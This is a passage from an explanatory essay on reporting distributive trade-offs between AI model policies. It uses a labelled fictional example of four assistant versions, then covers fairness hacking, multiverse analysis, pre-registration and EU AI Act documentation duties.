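The example below fills in all ten items. The company, regions, panel and dates are fictional. It opens with a summary for people who will read nothing else:

> The company will replace policy D, the current version of the assistant, with policy C. The average user will save 14 hours a month instead of 7. Users in the North will save 6 hours, one hour less than now. C is the best of the four policies for anyone whose aversion to inequality (ε) is below about 6. B is the best for anyone who gives near-absolute priority to the worst-off region. Neither A nor D is the best under any welfare rule that treats people alike and counts every gain, and every transfer from better-off to worse-off people, as an improvement.

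| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Benefit | Hours saved per user per month. Zero means no time saved compared with the software people used before the assistant. |
| Population | All current users, in five regions with equal numbers of users. The figures are regional averages and leave out differences within regions. They also leave out people who do not use the assistant. |
| Rule | Atkinson welfare with ε = 2. An extra hour counts four times as much for one user as for another who saves twice as many hours. |
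| Who chose it, and when | A panel of 60 users answered questions about trade-offs in March, and the median answer implied an ε of 2. The company published this value in April and tested the policies in May. Seven panel members gave answers that favour B. |
| Options | A, B, C and D. The company tested no others. |
| Dominance | C dominates A, and B dominates D. Neither B nor C dominates the other. C only ties with A at two points, so sampling error could overturn that result. |
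| Crossover | B overtakes C when ε is above about 6.2. An extra hour then counts more than 70 times as much for one user as for another who saves twice as many hours. B also wins if η is above 3.9 (extended Gini), if κ is above 0.8 (Kolm), or if only the worst-off 44 per cent or fewer count. |
| Loss under rival rules | C loses at most 20 per cent (1.5 hours), under maximin. B loses at most 29 per cent (4 hours), under the plain average. |
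| Sampling error | Each regional figure has a standard error of 1 hour. At ε = 2, C leads B by about 2.2 standard errors. If the North's true figure under C is 5 hours, the crossover falls to about 3.5. If it is 7, the crossover rises to about 20. |
| Outcome vectors (North, East, South, West, Centre) | A: 2, 12, 12, 12, 12. B: 7.5, 7.5, 7.5, 7.5, 20. C: 6, 8, 12, 16, 28. D: 7, 7, 7, 7, 7. |

The summary states that the North loses an hour, which readers could not have learned from the mean or any index. It also does not call C the most equal policy, because C has the highest Gini index of the four. Someone who wanted only to minimise an index would still choose D.

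### How reports mislead

Developers can choose the index after seeing which one makes their preferred policy look good. Meding and Hagendorff (2023), in *Fairness Hacking*, compare this with p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. They trained a model on an American health survey to predict how much care people would use, then compared its results for black and white people on 12 metrics. Four metrics indicated bias against white people and eight indicated bias against black people, so both a defender and a critic of the model could have found a metric to cite.

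Their count puts every metric on one side or the other, so it may include differences due to chance. But metrics can disagree even when the gap is large. In simulated data where accuracy for two groups differed by 70 percentage points, three metrics still showed no bias.

People can also disagree this way without meaning to mislead. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were more likely than white ones to get a medium or high risk score from COMPAS. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both races. Both statements could be true because the overall rates of reoffending differed between the two groups. Meding and Hagendorff do not accuse either side of fairness hacking.

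A developer can also hide a gap by testing many groups. In the health survey, one metric showed a racial gap of 12.1 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.3 to 23.8. Analysts who test many attributes are supposed to widen their intervals, because some gaps will appear by chance. After a correction for all 134 attributes in the data, the interval included zero. A developer could therefore test race alongside a hundred irrelevant attributes and truthfully report that the racial gap was not significant. Naming the relevant attributes in advance prevents this.

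Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, show that a developer can change a fairness score a great deal while keeping the same metric and the same model. Their models predicted which Americans had public health insurance. The metric compared racial groups' true positive rates and false positive rates and took the larger gap, so 0 was the best score and 1 the worst. They evaluated each model in 28 ways, varying three decisions:

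- whether to compare all racial groups with one another, or only the majority with everyone else
- whether to leave some groups out of the test
- whether to test on everyone or on a subset, such as people in Los Angeles

The score changed by at least 0.9 for 94.51 per cent of the models. One model scored 0.638 in the standard evaluation and a perfect 0 in another.

Very small groups probably explain part of this. The smallest racial category made up about 0.01 per cent of the data, so a few errors can push its error rate close to 0 or 1. Maximin is also sensitive to errors in very small groups. The 94.51 per cent figure may therefore not hold for metrics that average over everyone, but it is a good reason to distrust a fairness score reported without group sizes.

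Reporting an index without the mean is a simpler way to mislead. If the company went back from C to D, it could report that the Gini index had fallen from 0.30 to zero, even though the average benefit had halved and four of the five regions were worse off.

Averaging several indices into one score hides the choice of index but doesn't remove it, because the result still depends on which indices are included. The average of the Gini and Theil indices is 0.135 for A and 0.152 for B, so A counts as more equal. If the Atkinson index at ε = 1 replaces the Theil index, the averages are 0.161 and 0.144, and B counts as more equal. The indices also have different maximums, so an unweighted average can unintentionally give one more influence than another.

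The range of ε shown in a chart can also mislead. A chart from 0 to 3 would show C ahead throughout, so the developer could call the decision robust. But the median answers in the British survey of life satisfaction implied values from about 3 to 7, so the chart would leave out views that many people hold. A chart from 0 to 100 would have the opposite problem, since B would be ahead for 94 per cent of its width. It is better to give the crossover as a number, explain what that value implies and list maximin separately.

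### Multiverse analysis and pre-registration

Simson and colleagues propose *multiverse analysis* as a remedy. Psychologists developed it to check whether a finding depends on how researchers chose to process their data. The analyst lists the decisions behind a result and the plausible options for each, repeats the analysis for every combination, and publishes all the results.

A small multiverse analysis of policies A to D could combine six rules with two zero points and two ways of grouping people. The second zero point also counts the 10 hours that everyone already saves with older software. The second grouping splits one region into equal halves, whose hours saved differ only under B (5 and 10 hours). The table shows which policy ranks first under each combination.

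| Rule | Original figures | Different zero | Split region | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | C | C | C | C |
| Mean × (1 − Gini) | C | C | C | C |
| Atkinson, ε = 1 | C | C | C | C |
| Atkinson, ε = 2 | C | C | C | C |
| Atkinson, ε = 7 | B | C | C | C |
| Maximin | B | B | D | D |

C wins in 19 of the 24 combinations, B in three and D in two. D's two wins weaken the company's claim that no reasonable rule chooses D. B dominates D when the developer compares whole regions, but not when the split separates out people who save only 5 hours under B. The claim therefore depends on how the developer grouped people, and the company should say so in its report.

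The analyst decides what goes into the table, and adding more rules with high values of ε would give B more wins, so C's 19 wins do not mean that it has a 79 per cent chance of being the right choice. The table is useful because it shows which decisions matter. Someone who accepts any of the first four rules can ignore the disputes about the zero and the split region, while someone who favours maximin needs to settle the dispute about the split region.

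Simson and colleagues also varied nine decisions about how to build the model, such as whether to include race and how to group ages. The 61,440 resulting combinations had fairness scores from 0 to 1. The method of splitting the data into training and test sets explained 37.5 per cent of the variation by itself, and its interaction with the cut-off for a positive prediction explained another 31.3 per cent. Few developers would consider either a decision about fairness. This was a single case study, so the same decisions may matter less elsewhere.

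Running every combination can take a lot of computation, but a sample may be enough. When the researchers used a random 1 per cent of their results, their estimates of each decision's importance had a correlation of 0.996 with those from the full set. The rank correlation was only 0.53, so a small sample can identify the few decisions that matter most but doesn't reliably rank the rest. Changing only the evaluation takes even less computation, because it doesn't require retraining.

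A developer can still give the most prominence to the most flattering of these results. *Pre-registration* makes this harder because the developer must record the benefit, groups, rule and parameter with a neutral party before seeing results. Meding and Hagendorff recommend it for fairness metrics because it is used against p-hacking, but they do not test whether it works for fairness metrics. A developer who knew from earlier versions which rule favoured which policy could still choose the rule to suit the policy, so it helps if the people who choose the rule have not seen those earlier results.

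It could also bind people to a value they would reject once they understood it. A panel might choose ε = 2 and then be surprised by what it implies for a particular group. People often learn what they think of a principle by seeing its consequences, so forbidding any change would be unreasonable. If the panel changes its mind, the developer can publish the results under both the registered rule and the new one, and explain why the panel changed it.

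### What current rules require

*Model cards* are short documents that describe a model's intended uses and test results, often with separate results for different groups. *System cards* are longer documents that describe an AI system's abilities and safety tests, and AI companies write them about their own systems. Group results can form part of an outcome vector if they measure a benefit, but neither format requires a developer to compare welfare functions. Meding and Hagendorff call model cards a good first step and want additional checklists that address fairness hacking.

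The European Union's AI Act comes closer. *Annex IV*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires providers of high-risk systems to document "what the system is designed to optimise for" and the relevance of its parameters. They must also report accuracy for specific groups and explain their main design choices and why their performance metrics are appropriate.

A provider that trained a system to maximise Atkinson welfare would presumably have to disclose the function and its ε. But a provider that maximised average accuracy could apparently say so in one sentence, without working out whether another rule would have led to a different system. The annex covers trade-offs only in the technical solutions a provider adopts to meet the Act's requirements.

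These duties do not apply yet, because a regulation of 8 July 2026, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, postponed them from August 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. High-risk systems already on the market before the rules apply will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, according to the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

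Even then, the public may not see the documentation, because it exists to let national authorities and certification bodies check compliance. Small and medium-sized firms can submit a simplified version. Technical standards might eventually give more detail on which metrics to use, but they are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard, on quality management.

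Providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have had a similar duty since 2 August 2025, though for models released before that date they have until August 2027. Their documentation must also cover what the model is designed to optimise for, according to the legal text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Providers must give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A voluntary code of practice recommends publishing it, the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes.

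*Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (Chan, 2026) explains that companies that sign the code also commit to describing the principles a model should follow and how it should prioritise them. A developer could state a distributive value in that description. But Chan's example is a conflict between a user's instructions and the system prompt, rather than between two users' interests.

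It is unclear whether any developer publishes all ten items. LinkedIn's account of how it uses the Atkinson index leaves out the value of ε. The seven measures of Twitter's feed describe how it distributed attention, but they don't explain a choice between policies.

### Objections

A report with several rules may confuse readers. Meding and Hagendorff think it may be wrong to report every metric, because metrics are based on different ideas of fairness and can contradict each other. They would report only those that the developer can justify. Simson and colleagues want developers to publish the complete results. A developer can largely satisfy both by leading with the chosen rule and its crossover, as the company's summary does, and putting the rest in an appendix. Readers may still find it uncomfortable that the rules disagree, but the rules would disagree even if the developer didn't report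 it.

Companies may also object that the figures are trade secrets. Competitors could use outcome vectors to see how well a product serves each market, though not to learn the model's weights or training data. But secrecy also has a drawback, because outsiders can rarely detect fairness hacking in proprietary systems, as Meding and Hagendorff point out.

A company could keep its figures confidential by multiplying every benefit under every policy by the same undisclosed number. If that number is 3, C's vector becomes (18, 24, 36, 48, 84). The dominance results, the crossovers for ε and η, and the percentage losses all stay the same, although Kolm's κ has to be rescaled. Readers would no longer know whether the worst-off region saves six hours or six minutes, so the company should let a regulator or an independent evaluator see the real figures.

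The last objection is that so many rules will leave developers unable to decide. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a small change in p can sometimes produce a very different policy. They also note that an older approach, listing every policy that cannot be improved for one person without harming another, usually gives a long list and no guidance on how to choose. But their own method produces short lists, and in the running example developers have to answer only one question, about priority for the worst-off.

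The developer will have to decide while some people still disagree about the answer. Waiting for agreement also favours one side, because the company's users have policy D in the meantime.
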